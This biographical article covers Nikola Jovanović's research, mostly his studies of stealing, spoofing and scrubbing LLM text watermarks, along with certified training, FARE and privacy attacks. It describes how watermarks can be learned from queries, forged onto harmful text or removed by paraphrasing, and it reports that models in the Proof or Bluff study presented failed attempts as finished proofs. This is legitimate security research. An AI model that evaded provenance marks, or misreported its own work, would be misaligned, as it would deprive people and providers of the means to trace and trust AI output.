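# Nikola Jovanović: research career and work on LLM watermarking

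## Education, doctoral research and industry work

Nikola Jovanović is a machine learning researcher who did his doctoral work at ETH Zurich, in Martin Vechev's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab. He first worked on privacy and on mathematical guarantees for neural networks, such as proofs that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer. Since 2024 he has worked mainly on watermarks, hidden signals that let a company recognise text or images its AI produced. The author index csauthors, under *Nikola Jovanovic*, lists 29 papers from 2018 to 2025, a few of them early versions of later ones. Eleven of the papers, all from 2024 or 2025, concern watermarks.

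In 2024, Jovanović, Robin Staab and Vechev showed that an outsider can learn enough about a watermark's secret rules, just by querying the model, to fake or remove the watermark. The study brought this work to non-specialists, and MIT Technology Review covered it, according to the SRI Lab's news page. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models will produce watermarked text, as Bergmann (2026) reported for IBM in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*.

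### How an LLM watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. An LLM watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds to these draws so that it can recognise the text later. Readers should not notice the watermark, because there are often several good choices for the next word and the watermark only changes how likely each one is.

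Most of Jovanović's watermarking papers deal with a family of schemes that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The provider keeps a secret watermark key. Before each new token, the provider's software combines the key with the previous few tokens (h of them) and uses the result to split the vocabulary pseudorandomly into "green" and "red" tokens. The green tokens make up a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, often a quarter or a half. The software then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, which makes green tokens more likely, though the model can still choose a red token when the context strongly favors it. The split changes with the preceding tokens unless h is 0, in which case the same tokens are always green and an outsider can work out the list much more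 easily.

The detector is the statistical test that uses the key to decide whether a text carries the watermark. It does not have to run the language model. It recomputes the colour of each token and counts the green ones. If a text of T tokens contains S green ones, the detector computes

p = Pr(X ≥ S), where X follows a binomial distribution with T − h trials and success probability γ.

The p-value is the probability that an unwatermarked text would contain at least that many green tokens by chance. If γ is 0.25 and the detector scores 200 tokens, about 50 would be green by chance. If it finds 80, p is about two in a million, which is strong evidence of a watermark. In a 20-token passage, the same 40% share would turn up by chance about one time in ten, so short texts are hard to judge.

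The provider chooses how small p must be before it flags a text. This threshold sets the false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would expect about 100 false alarms.

Attackers can try to cause either kind of error. Scrubbing means rewriting watermarked text so that the detector misses the watermark, which a student or a propagandist might want to do. Spoofing means producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to a provider. This could make a company seem responsible for libel or bomb-making instructions that its model never wrote. Watermark stealing, the subject of the 2024 study, makes both attacks easier by approximating the watermark's secret rules from the model's outputs.

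### From Belgrade to Zurich

Jovanović's first listed paper, *Towards Sparse Hierarchical Graph Classifiers*, came out in November 2018, when he was at the Faculty of Computing of Union University in Belgrade. His co-authors were Catalina Cangea, Petar Veličković, Thomas Kipf and Pietro Liò. Kipf and Veličković had already introduced two standard designs for graph neural networks, which process data in the form of nodes and links, such as molecules or social networks.

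Cangea and her four co-authors wanted to reduce the memory needed to classify whole graphs. To classify a graph, a network has to condense many nodes into a single summary. An earlier method did this by merging nodes into clusters, and its memory use grew with the square of the number of nodes. Their network instead kept only the highest-scoring nodes at each stage, so its memory use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph, and its accuracy stayed competitive. As a visual check, they plotted the summaries of 499 graphs from Collab, a collection of scientific collaboration networks, and the three classes formed clear clusters.

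By February 2021 he was publishing from ETH Zurich, and two preprints from that month show his change of direction. He wrote *Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* with Zhao Meng, Lukas Faber and Roger Wattenhofer, who leads ETH's distributed computing group. In contrastive learning, a network learns without labels by treating two altered copies of the same graph as a matching pair. The team chose some of the alterations to mislead the network, so that what it learned would be more robust to attacks. The other preprint, on certified training, was his first with Vechev, who is a co-author on every later paper in his dblp bibliography (*Nikola Jovanovic 0001*), which runs to May 2025.

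Publication records show when papers appeared, but not which degrees Jovanović took in Belgrade and Zurich, when his doctorate formally began, or whether and when he defended a thesis.

### The SRI Lab and his collaborators

Vechev came to machine learning from programming languages research. Born in Sofia, he took his doctorate at Cambridge and worked at IBM's research centre in New York from 2007 to 2011 before joining ETH, according to his page at the SRI Lab. He also founded INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, and co-founded three companies: DeepCode, which finds errors in software; ChainSecurity, which checks the security of blockchain programs; and LatticeFlow, which works on the reliability of AI models. His group had long built tools that prove what a computer program can and cannot do, and it later released one for neural networks, called ERAN. Jovanović's early work on provable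 guarantees fits this line of research. He kept some of its habits in his watermarking papers, especially an interest in what a detector can establish with a known error rate.

The people he published with most often changed as his subject did.

| Collaborator | Joint work with Jovanović |
|---|---|
| Mislav Balunović | Certified training, fair representation learning, privacy, COMPL-AI and the mathematics benchmarks (2021–2025) |
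| Dimitar I. Dimitrov | Fair representation learning and attacks on federated learning (2022–2024) |
| Maximilian Baader | Certified training (2021–2022), then a watermark for tracing the use of documents, and BaxBench (2024–2025) |
| Robin Staab | Data minimisation, fairness, watermark stealing and most of the text-watermark papers after it (2023–2025) |
| Thibaud Gloaguen | Detecting watermarks from outside, signs of spoofing, and watermarks for open-source and diffusion language models (2024–2025) |

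According to his SRI Lab page, Gloaguen began this work as a master's student in statistics and started a doctorate under Vechev in May 2025. Balunović finished his own doctorate in the group and later co-founded Invariant Labs.

Several names are easily confused. A different Nikola Jovanovic works at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan, and dblp lists the two separately. Nikola Konstantinov, who was a postdoctoral fellow with Vechev and now works at INSAIT, also studied robustness and fairness, and he and Jovanović co-wrote the COMPL-AI paper. Dimitar K. Dimitrov, a former doctoral student of the group who moved to ChainSecurity, is a different person from the Dimitar I. Dimitrov in the table.

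Several papers from the middle years of this list concern privacy. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Each sends only a gradient, a set of numbers describing how its data would adjust the model. In 2022 Balunović, Dimitrov, Jovanović and Vechev presented LAMP, an attack that recovers a participant's private text from the gradient. It searches for words that would produce the same gradient and uses a language model to favour candidates that read like real sentences. A later paper, with Kostadin Garov, showed how a malicious server could hide such an attack from participants who were checking for one. Jovanović also worked on defences. With Marc Fischer and Samuel Steffen he combined encrypted computation with reliability guarantees, so that a client could get a prediction without revealing the input. With Staab and Balunović he studied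 data minimisation, for instance recording an age bracket when a model does not need the exact age.

This habit of taking the attacker's side and then the defender's carried over into his work on watermarks.

### Internship at Meta

Jovanović's only documented industry position is an internship at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group. Three 2025 papers, all written with Meta researcher Pierre Fernandez, include a note about the internship. The first, a June paper by Jovanović and colleagues, applied text-style watermarks to image generators that work token by token. His affiliations on that paper are Meta FAIR and ETH Zurich, so the internship had begun by then.

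*Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking* (Fernandez, Souček and colleagues, September 2025) presents an add-on for existing image watermarks. It trains two networks to work out how someone has cropped, rotated or flipped a picture, so that software can undo the change before looking for the main watermark. Jovanović shares equal credit with the first two authors. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, October 2025) describes an attack that copies a watermark from a single image onto others. The notes don't give the internship's dates or make clear whether the three projects came from a single internship.

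The October paper lists Jovanović under ETH Zurich alone and describes the Meta work as done during an internship. ETH Zurich is his latest dated affiliation, but this does not establish where he works at the end of 2026. His undated Hugging Face profile lists his interests as "Trustworthy AI, Watermarking" and links to a personal page at the SRI Lab.

### Benchmarks for law, code and mathematics

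Alongside his watermarking research, Jovanović worked on several SRI Lab projects that measured what language models could do. Each had many authors, and someone else usually led the work.

The European Union's AI Act requires qualities such as robustness and fairness, but in general legal language that gives engineers little to test. In COMPL-AI, from October 2024, Philipp Guldimann and colleagues translated the Act's principles into technical requirements, matched them to benchmarks and tested twelve language models. The colleagues included Pavol Bielik and Petar Tsankov, two co-founders of LatticeFlow. They found shortcomings in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. A good score is evidence of how a model behaves on the chosen tests, but it does not establish legal compliance, which regulators and courts decide.

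BaxBench followed in February 2025, with Mark Vero and Niels Mündler as first authors. It has 392 tasks in which a model must write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on a server and handles users' data. The team tested whether each program worked and then attacked it. The best model at the time wrote working programs for about 60% of the tasks, and the attacks succeeded on roughly half of those programs. Many coding benchmarks test only whether a program works, so they would have counted the insecure ones as successes.

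The other three projects concern mathematics, and each addresses the problem that a model can reach a correct final answer by guessing or because the answer was in its training data. *MathConstruct* (February 2025) uses competition problems that ask for an object with stated properties, such as an arrangement of numbers that meets several conditions. Such objects are hard to guess, but a short program can check them. Balunović, Jasper Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues could also vary a problem's numbers to see whether a model could still solve it. MathArena, which the group described in a May 2025 paper, tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems come out, before the solutions can enter training data.

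For *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025), Ivo Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues including Jovanović tested leading reasoning models on full written proofs instead of final answers. They gave the models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release, and human experts marked each proof out of seven points. On average the models earned less than 5% of the total, about two points out of 42. They also tended to present failed attempts as finished proofs. Some of the same models were scoring close to top human contestants in competitions that mark only the final answer, so the result showed that they were much better at finding answers than at justifying them.

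The test was small, with six problems from one contest, and its 5% figure for the models of March 2025 was soon out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that the team added within weeks, scored about 25%. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of the 42 points for written proofs marked by human graders.

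## Certified robustness and fairness research

Much of Jovanović's earlier doctoral research was about guarantees on model behavior, which, unlike benchmarks, also cover cases nobody tested. He was first author of two good examples, a paper on robustness and one on fairness.

### What a robustness certificate proves

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Training on such altered images makes these errors less likely, but tests can only show that the attacks tried have failed. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size, ε, can alter the network's classification of a particular input. If ε is 0.3 and brightness runs from 0 to 1, the certificate covers any change that makes each pixel up to 0.3 lighter or darker. It does not cover other kinds of change, such as rotating the image.

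An exact check takes too long for most networks, so certification methods usually rely on a convex relaxation, a simplified over-estimate of the network's possible outputs. If the correct answer scores highest for every output in the over-estimate, the network is provably robust for that input. Otherwise, either the network is not robust or the estimate is too loose to prove that it is.

Interval bound propagation, the loosest common relaxation, tracks only a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. Most layers compute weighted sums. If the inputs to such a layer have interval centres μ and radii r, the outputs have centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r, where W holds the weights, |W| their absolute values, and b the added constants. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, usually follows, and the method applies it to both ends of each interval.

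*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy network to show how loose interval bounds can be. The network has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes a + b and a − b, which both range from −2 to 2, or from 0 to 2 after the ReLU. One output adds the two neurons, so its interval runs from 0 to 4. The true maximum is only 2, because a + b and a − b cannot both be large at once, but interval bounds ignore this dependence. DeepZ, a tighter relaxation, encloses each ReLU between two sloping lines, which preserves some of the neurons' dependence on a and b and gives an upper bound of 3. If the network classifies correctly whenever this output stays below 3.5, the DeepZ bound is tight enough to prove robustness, while the interval bound is not.

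### The paradox of certified training

Ordinary networks are hard to certify with any relaxation, so certified training uses the relaxation during training. At each step, it computes the worst scores that the bounds allow and adjusts the weights to improve them. In practice, training with tighter relaxations often gave worse networks, even though Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best network the tighter one could certify is at least as good.

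The table shows their results for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3. The tightness score summarises how many images each relaxation can certify on an ordinarily trained network as ε grows. The last column gives the share of test images certified after training with each relaxation.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified |
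|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

The pattern was similar on three other image datasets, with some exceptions. CROWN-IBP (R) slightly outperformed intervals for one network on pictures of clothing. The paradox also rarely appeared when ε was small. For example, a dense MNIST network reached 92.5% with DeepZ and 89.5% with intervals at ε = 0.1.

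Intervals can work well in training because the network adapts to them. When the team trained the dense network with intervals at ε = 0.3, intervals certified 74.0% of the images, while DeepZ, normally much tighter, certified only 25.5%. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) later measured this adaptation by the ratio of the exact output range to the range that intervals give. A ratio of 1 means the interval bounds are exact.

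To explain why training with tighter bounds goes wrong, Jovanović and colleagues pointed to two properties of the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

One property is the continuity of the bound as the weights change. CROWN chooses between two lower bounds for a ReLU, depending on whether the neuron's interval reaches further above or below zero. Take the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For every w from −1 to 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 while w is zero or negative, but once w becomes positive, CROWN switches to the other bound and the result drops to just above 0. Training follows the slope at the current weights, which doesn't reflect this drop.

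The other property, sensitivity, describes how complicated the bounds become as the weights change. The team shifted the first layer's weights by an amount δ and wrote the final bounds as fractions of polynomials in δ. Sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have. For intervals it is 1, so the bounds are piecewise linear in δ. For DeepZ and CROWN, the slopes of the enclosing lines depend on the weights, and the effect multiplies from layer to layer. The degree can reach 2·3^B·M^(B+1), where M is the number of neurons per layer and B grows with depth. With 100 neurons per layer and B = 1, that is 60,000. This is a worst case, but such a loss can have many local minima where training gets stuck.

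The team found both problems in real networks during training. But the five relaxations differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot settle the cause. The most useful evidence comes from a more controlled experiment, in which the team deliberately widened the interval bounds, either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumped as the bounds changed. At one setting, the constant version certified 80.0% of MNIST images on average over four runs. A version with few jumps, which was slightly tighter, certified 81.8%, and one with very many jumps certified 57.0%. The two jumping versions were about equally tight, so the jumps are the likely reason for the drop.

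They also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but fixing one problem often loosened the bounds or introduced another, and no repaired version beat intervals. Their argument is weakest for hBox, which trailed intervals by only three points in the main test and beat them, 81.8% to 80.7%, when the team trained the same network on a tenth of the data.

### How later research treated the explanation

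If jumps and dips in the loss explain why tight relaxations train worse, removing them should let tight relaxations outperform looser ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by replacing the loss at each setting of the weights with an average over nearby random settings. With ordinary training, intervals certified 91.2% of inputs and DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, certified 90.0%. With the faster of their two smoothing methods, intervals certified 90.5% and DeepPoly 91.9%. This is good support for the explanation, although the gain over ordinary interval training was under one point and the test was not independent, since Baader and Vechev worked on both papers. Balauca and colleagues credit the explanation jointly to Jovanović's team and to Sungyoon Lee and colleagues,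 who studied the same puzzle in 2021.

Other researchers have mostly accepted the explanation and continued to use interval bounds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes the success of the loosest relaxations to their relative smoothness and continuity. De Palma describes the best recent methods as combining a loss from an actual attack, which underestimates the worst case, with a loss from interval bounds, which overestimates it. After training, a slower, more exact method certifies the model. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art certified training relies on interval bounds.

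Small differences between these methods need to be interpreted cautiously. *CTBENCH* (2024) compared them under equal conditions and found that the advantage of newer algorithms shrank considerably once the older ones were well tuned.

### FARE: a limit on unfairness for any later classifier

Fair representation learning transforms data so that models trained on it cannot easily discriminate by a sensitive attribute such as sex or age. One team in a company, the data producer, transforms the records once, and other teams train their own classifiers on the result. The producer does not know what those teams will predict or which kind of model they will use, and some team might even want to discriminate. Testing a few classifiers therefore gives little assurance that the next one will be as fair.

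Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, measured unfairness by demographic parity distance, the gap between two groups in the share of positive decisions. If a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the distance is 0.15. Their guarantee starts from a known result. Any classifier that treats the groups differently also carries information about who belongs to which group, so its unfairness cannot exceed

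2 × BA − 1,

where BA is the accuracy of the best possible guesser of group membership, with both groups counted equally. For representations from a neural network, nobody can compute the best guesser, because the representations can take endlessly many values.

FARE restricts the encoder, the program that transforms the records, to a small number of possible outputs, or cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same representation. Suppose there are three cells, which contain 50%, 30% and 20% of one group and 30%, 30% and 40% of the other. The best strategy for guessing a person's group from their cell is to pick the group with the larger share in that cell, which gives an accuracy of (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. The limit on the gap between the groups' approval rates is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. A classifier that approves only people in the first cell reaches this limit, and no classifier that uses these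 representations can exceed it.

The producer has only a sample, so the true shares are uncertain. Jovanović and colleagues add a margin for error in three steps, each on a separate part of the data:

1. They bound each group's share of the whole population.
2. They bound the mix of groups within every cell. Both this step and the first use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which rest on the binomial distribution, as does the p-value of the watermark detector described earlier.
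3. They bound the average over all cells with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one.

The three steps share a total error probability of 5%, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence for every possible classifier, without any assumption about the shape of the data. However, the sample must come from the population on which the classifiers will be used. Each cell must also contain enough people to give a narrow interval, which limits the number of cells.

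The team formed the cells with a decision tree that splits people by features such as age or education. It favours splits that help predict a chosen label while keeping the sensitive groups mixed. In one small tree, a single cell held everyone older than 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

On US census data and hospital records, FARE balanced accuracy and fairness about as well as earlier methods or better. Its best accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points below that of a classifier trained on the original data. One representation of the hospital records gave 79.3% accuracy and an observed unfairness of 0.262, with a certified limit of 0.391. The team then trained 24 more classifiers on that representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the limit.

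The certificates were tighter on the larger census dataset. They were much looser in some tests on new prediction tasks, where the limit was as high as 0.73 for classifiers whose observed unfairness was 0.20 or less. In *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023) proposed another method that lets the user set the limit in advance and covers all later models and tasks.

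### Criticism of the field's evaluations

In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024), Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues pointed out that most researchers trained and evaluated their fair representations on the same single task, although such representations are meant to serve many tasks that nobody knows in advance. This criticism also applied to FARE. The paper gives the example of a representation that is good for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. Replacing each person's whole record with that yes-or-no prediction gives the same accuracy and fairness in the usual evaluation, but makes the data useless for almost anything else.

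They proposed four criteria for better tests:

- The dataset should be large and include at least one new task besides the one used in training.
- The sensitive attribute should matter for every task, but not so much that fairness rules out useful accuracy.
- At least one new task should be roughly uncorrelated with the training task.
- The tasks should be neither too easy nor too hard, with an ordinary classifier reaching about 70% to 90% accuracy.

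Their benchmark, TransFair, applies these criteria to census and hospital data, with four new tasks for each. The team tested five methods, including FARE. All five did reasonably well on tasks that resembled the training task and worse on the others. On some hospital tasks, representations designed to be fair led to more unfairness than the original data did. The tests covered two datasets, one measure of fairness and one simple type of classifier.

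FARE seemed the best of the five on the training tasks, but a rival was as good or slightly better on other tasks. This criticism concerns how useful the data remains, and FARE's guarantee still holds for any task. Pouget and colleagues built a version of FARE that tries to preserve the original records instead of predicting one label, and it did better on unrelated tasks. But they let it use up to 12,800 cells, and it is generally impossible to compute the certificate above 200. A user of FARE may therefore have to choose between a provable limit and data that serves many purposes.

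### Privacy

In *From Principle to Practice*, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2023) adapted FARE's decision tree to protect privacy through vertical data minimisation, which means collecting less detail about each person. In one employment dataset, they reduced 196 possible answers to 34 broader ones, with everyone aged 20 to 63 in a single age group. This raised the classifier's error by only one percentage point. An attacker who tried to reconstruct the personal details was wrong 23% of the time on average, close to the 27.5% error of always guessing the most common answer.

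Averages can hide the risk to individuals, so Staab and colleagues defined eight attackers with different goals and knowledge. All eight know how the answers were grouped and hold a small sample of full records. Some also know other facts about their target, and one reports only its most confident guesses, which were more often right. The team measured risk against these attackers but left formal guarantees to future work, suggesting FARE's approach as a possible route. The two federated-learning attacks described earlier appeared as *LAMP* and *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Jovanović's 2024 watermark study also relies on an explicit assumption about the attacker's access.

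## The 2024 watermark stealing study and his public position

By early 2024, OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and other companies had pledged to watermark their AI systems' output, and the EU was about to require it by law. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) argued in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* that researchers had greatly overestimated existing text watermarks and still understood little about how they would hold up against a determined attacker. This contradicted some researchers' suggestion that the watermarks might already be good enough.

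### How a green-list detector reaches a verdict

The team attacked watermarks of the green-list family described earlier, whose detector counts "green" tokens. Instead of the exact binomial probability, the detector can use a z-score, which is quicker to compute:

z = (n_green − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ))

Here n_green is the number of green tokens, L is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The numerator is how many more green tokens the text has than expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which is how much the number of green tokens typically varies by chance.

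In the earlier example of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, where chance gives about 50 green tokens, the standard deviation is about 6.1. A text with 100 green tokens has a z of about 8.2, which practically never happens without a watermark. A text with 55 has a z of about 0.8, and more than one in five unwatermarked texts would score at least that high.

The scheme's inventors set the threshold at z = 4, which requires 75 green tokens out of 200 and gives roughly one false alarm in 30,000 texts. Jovanović and his co-authors allowed at most one false alarm in 1,000, which requires about 69 green tokens. They argued that false accusations are harmful and that many earlier evaluations had used unrealistically high false alarm rates.

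### What the attacker knows

The attacker in the study can send prompts to the watermarked model and read its answers, as any customer can. The attacker also knows there is a watermark and how the scheme works, but not the key. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a standard security rule that a system should stay safe even if everything except the key is public. The attacker also has a second, openly available language model.

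Some attackers might also be able to query the provider's detector, or might have text that the same model wrote before the provider added the watermark. The main results assume the attacker has neither advantage, which makes the attack harder.

Broadly, the attack compares watermarked answers with ordinary text to estimate which words the watermark favours, then uses that estimate to imitate or avoid the pattern.

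### Results for five schemes

The team tested five green-list schemes, which differ mainly in what determines the green list. The table shows results for one watermarked 7-billion-parameter model responding to writing prompts. A forged text counts as a success only if the detector flags it and GPT-4 judges it well written. A scrubbed text has to keep the meaning of the original.

| Scheme | The green list depends on | Spoofing | Scrubbing, paraphraser alone | Scrubbing after stealing |
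|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | the key only | 79% | 11% | 94% |
| KGW-Hard | the key and one preceding token (red tokens forbidden) | 89% | not tested | not tested |
| KGW-Soft | the key and one preceding token | 82% | 26% | 85% |
| KGW2-Sum | the key and three preceding tokens | 54% | 79% | 98% |
| KGW2-SelfHash | the key, three preceding tokens and the candidate token itself | 81% | 2% | 90% |

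SelfHash was the main target because other researchers had recommended it as the most promising scheme and considered it safe from spoofing. In the main tests, spoofing and scrubbing each succeeded against it more than 80% of the time on average. The queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. The attacker pays this once and can then forge any number of texts.

Spoofing worked about as well on harmful text. One of the watermarked models refused every harmful request in the test set, but the team could still put that model's watermark on harmful answers from a different model. Safety training therefore doesn't protect a provider from being falsely blamed for harmful text.

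The results also challenged a supposed trade-off between resistance to spoofing and resistance to scrubbing. If more preceding tokens determine the green list, an outsider has more lists to learn, so spoofing gets harder. But changing one word then also disturbs the lists for several later words, so scrubbing gets easier. Earlier researchers had concluded that a designer could accept more risk of spoofing in return for better protection against scrubbing. Jovanović and colleagues found that this does not work once someone has stolen the watermark, because knowing the favoured words helps with both attacks. SelfHash withstood the paraphrasing tool almost completely until the team combined the tool with stealing. The trade-off still seems to hold for attackers who have stolen nothing, since KGW2-Sum was the hardest scheme to spoof and by far the easiest to scrub with the paraphraser alone.

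These results come from open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters that the researchers watermarked themselves, and an AI judged the quality of the forgeries. However, Wu and Chandrasekaran independently noticed the same basic link between stealing and scrubbing at about the same time.

### "Better than nothing"

Despite these results, the three authors wrote that they were optimistic about LLM watermarks, though they wanted more research before anyone relied on them. In March 2024, Jovanović told MIT Technology Review, in *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text*, that watermarks remained the most promising way to detect AI-generated content but needed more research before large-scale use. He said people should keep their expectations modest until then, adding, "If it’s better than nothing, it is still useful."

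In the article, Staab instead emphasized that even the most advanced watermarks fell short of what regulators required. Soheil Feizi, who directs the Reliable AI Lab at the University of Maryland and did not take part in the study, had also found watermarks unreliable. He said the results showed the need for caution in deploying such detectors on a large scale.

These positions are compatible because the best available way to detect AI text can still fall short of a legal standard. Jovanović was comparing watermarks with other detection methods, while Staab was measuring them against a legal standard.

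The argument that watermarks are "better than nothing" holds up better for scrubbing than for spoofing. Removing a watermark leaves the reader roughly where they would have been without one. Forging one is worse because it creates false evidence, which people who trust the detector may believe. Much therefore depends on whether a provider can recognise a forgery.

### Traces in forged text

A year later, *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) showed that providers can often detect forged watermarks. A forger who learns from examples knows the colours only for word combinations that appeared often enough in those examples, and has to guess for rarer ones. The provider's software has the key, so it can determine the colours in both cases. Forged text therefore tends to have a higher proportion of green tokens where the wording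 is common.

The test looks for this link in a text that has already passed the watermark detector. It measures how strongly the colour of each token correlates with how often the surrounding combination of words appears in a large collection of web text. Genuine text can also show some correlation because of how the language model chooses its words. The more powerful version therefore has the provider's model write a new text and checks whether the suspicious text differs significantly from it. Another version skips this step and needs less computation, but it works only for some schemes and catches fewer forgeries.

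A false positive here means calling a genuine watermarked text a forgery. With that rate set at 1%, the share of forgeries that the test caught depended heavily on length:

| Length of text | Forgeries caught |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 16–62% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37–93% |
| 2,000 tokens | 73–100% |
| 3,000 tokens | 91–100% |

The ranges cover different watermark settings and two forgery methods, the 2024 stealing attack and training a model on watermarked text. Both methods left the same kind of trace, although they work quite differently.

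The 80% success rate in the 2024 study means forged texts usually fool the ordinary detector, but a provider may still expose them with a closer test. However, the forgeries averaged only about 450 tokens, so this test would miss many of them if the provider saw them one at a time. A provider can join several texts to reach the necessary length, but only if it knows they come from the same source.

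Gloaguen and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee that the test will catch a given share of forgeries, and they expect that a forger who adapts while learning the watermark might avoid leaving these traces. The test also assumes that the key has not leaked. Their experiments cover only forgeries learned from examples, not those made by changing a few words in a genuine watermarked text so that it says something the model never wrote but keeps most of its watermark.

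### From no known deployments to a legal duty

When Jovanović and his co-authors wrote the 2024 paper, they knew of no text watermark in use, so they reasoned that nobody could yet abuse their findings. Soon afterward, on May 14, 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that it was extending SynthID, its watermarking system, to text from the Gemini app and website.

In October 2024, Dathathri, See and colleagues described the method, SynthID-Text, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. They compared users' ratings of about 20 million watermarked and ordinary Gemini responses and found no significant difference. They also acknowledged that watermarks of this type are vulnerable to stealing, spoofing and scrubbing.

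Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is marked and detectable, as United Nations University explains. The duty applies to systems that enter the market after August 2, 2026, while systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

Anthropic explained its response that August in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). New Claude models use "a version of the SynthID-Text approach", and the company says it watermarks text to comply with the AI Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has since extended the watermark to older models, as far back as Claude Opus 3.

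Google and Anthropic both chose watermarks, which fits Jovanović's view that they were the most promising option. But large-scale use began before the research he had asked for was done. In December 2024, when Gemini had been using SynthID-Text for months, he and two colleagues wrote that its behaviour under attack was still largely unexplored.

In 2024, Jovanović's team argued that evaluations should treat watermark stealing as a threat in its own right. The European Commission (2026) has since taken up part of the problem in a study of marking techniques for AI-generated text, published in May. The study counts how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of a technique's reliability, and it describes the existing techniques as promising.

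### Why the 2024 success rates do not carry over

A green-list scheme gives every green token the same boost, whereas SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. It draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. The key and the four preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round.

With three rounds, for example, eight candidates start in four pairs. The candidate with the higher score in each pair advances, ties are broken at random, and the last candidate left becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments. To detect the watermark, software recomputes the scores for the whole text. The scores average about one half in ordinary text and more in watermarked text.

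Averaged over the random seeds that drive the tournament, each token's probability is the same as the one the model gave it. Researchers call such schemes non-distortionary, and they call green-list schemes distortionary because those shift the probabilities. Milis, Sander and colleagues note in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) that the watermarks in commercial use are non-distortionary. All five schemes in the stealing study were distortionary.

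Jovanović measured how much the design matters. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, ran the stealing attack against SynthID-Text without adapting it. They started from a green-list scheme that the attack could spoof 82% of the time and added SynthID-Text's features one by one:

- Using four preceding tokens instead of three cut the success rate to 15%, because there are far more combinations to learn.
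- The tournament reduced it to 9%. The team suspects that this is because the attack treats all green tokens as equally favoured, which is no longer true.
- SynthID-Text also switches the watermark off when the same preceding tokens recur within a response. This left less for the attacker to learn from and reduced the rate to 4%.

Tripling the number of queries raised the rate back to 15%, so more queries may make spoofing practical. The forgeries also contained traces like those in forged green-list text.

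Scrubbing showed the opposite pattern. An ordinary paraphrasing tool, without any stealing, removed the SynthID-Text watermark more than 90% of the time. The same tool removed SelfHash 2% of the time and KGW-Soft 26% of the time. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev attribute most of this weakness to the longer context, as expected from the old trade-off.

The team tested default settings on a single model with 7 billion parameters, and Anthropic uses its own version of the method, so the 4% and 90% figures do not measure how Gemini or Claude would fare. Larger models also tend to be more certain of the next word, which limits how much a watermark can affect word choice. A low success rate for one attack does not make a scheme safe from others. *DITTO* (2025), for example, reports highly effective spoofing of SynthID using a different attack.

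### What the providers say about limits

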